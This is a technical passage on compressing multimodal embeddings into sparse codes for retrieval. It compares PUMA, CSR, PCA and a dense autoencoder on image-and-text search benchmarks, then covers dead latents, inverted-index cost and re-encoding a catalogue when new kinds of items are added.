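The table shows nDCG@10 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B on three tasks. In CIRR and FashionIQ, the query is a picture plus a requested change, and in Fashion200K it is a description of clothing. The compressed versions are about the same size as each other.

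| Method | CIRR | FashionIQ | Fashion200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 42.4 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| PCA | 41.5 | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Dense autoencoder | 38.9 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| PUMA | 43.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

PUMA outperforms the full embedding on two of these tasks because it trains on examples from each one. The dense autoencoder trains on the same examples and achieves about three-quarters of PUMA's gain on Fashion200K, so most of that gain doesn't depend on sparsity. On the other two tasks, the dense autoencoder is a weak baseline. It scored lower than PCA even though it is linear and could have learned the same projection, which suggests that the training procedure didn't suit it.

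### Dead latents, common latents and new items

Dead latents affect very sparse codes most. When Guo and colleagues trained CSR on ImageNet, about 70% of latents were dead at k = 4 and 90% at k = 2. 8,192 latents can form about 34 million pairs, but if only a tenth of them work, there are only about 335,000 pairs, so far more items must share the same one. Lowering k gradually and using labels reduced the dead share at k = 2 to about 20%.

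Very common latents slow down an inverted index. If latent i is active in a share p_i of both items and queries, the average query reads N Σ p_i² entries from an index of N items. The minimum is Nk²/n, when all n latents are equally common. In the earlier example, that was 62,500 entries. A latent that is active in half of the million items has a list of 500,000 entries, eight times as many as 32 average lists combined.

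Wen and colleagues publish multiplication counts for sparse search that match the formula for perfectly even use of latents. With 90% of latents dead, the true number would be at least ten times higher. Use is even more uneven in PUMA, where fewer than 500 of the 32,768 latents were ever active on three datasets. With k = 128, an active latent's list would on average contain more than a quarter of the collection, and almost every query would have to visit almost every item. Using so few latents does reduce storage, because 9 bits are enough for each position, which cuts a code from 1,024 bytes to 656.

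Raising k doesn't always add information. On CIRR with a larger embedding model, PUMA's encoder gave only about 167 latents per vector a positive score on average. With k set to 160, 18% of the vectors had fewer than 160 positive scores, too few to fill their code.

A dictionary can work poorly on kinds of items it wasn't trained on. Wen and colleagues matched photographs and captions from COCO, a standard collection, and measured how often one of the first five results was correct. In one direction of the search, CSR with k = 64 scored 11.7 points below the full embedding when trained on COCO and 20.6 points below when trained on a different collection. Matryoshka embeddings lost similar amounts (11.8 and 21.8), so the problem is not limited to CSR.

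A shop that adds furniture to a catalogue of clothes can check the unexplained variance of the new items before relying on their codes. If the variance is high, the shop needs a new dictionary. Codes from two dictionaries can't be compared, because the same position stands for different latents, so the shop has to encode the whole catalogue again and rebuild the index. This requires the original dense vectors, so the shop should keep them on cheap storage.
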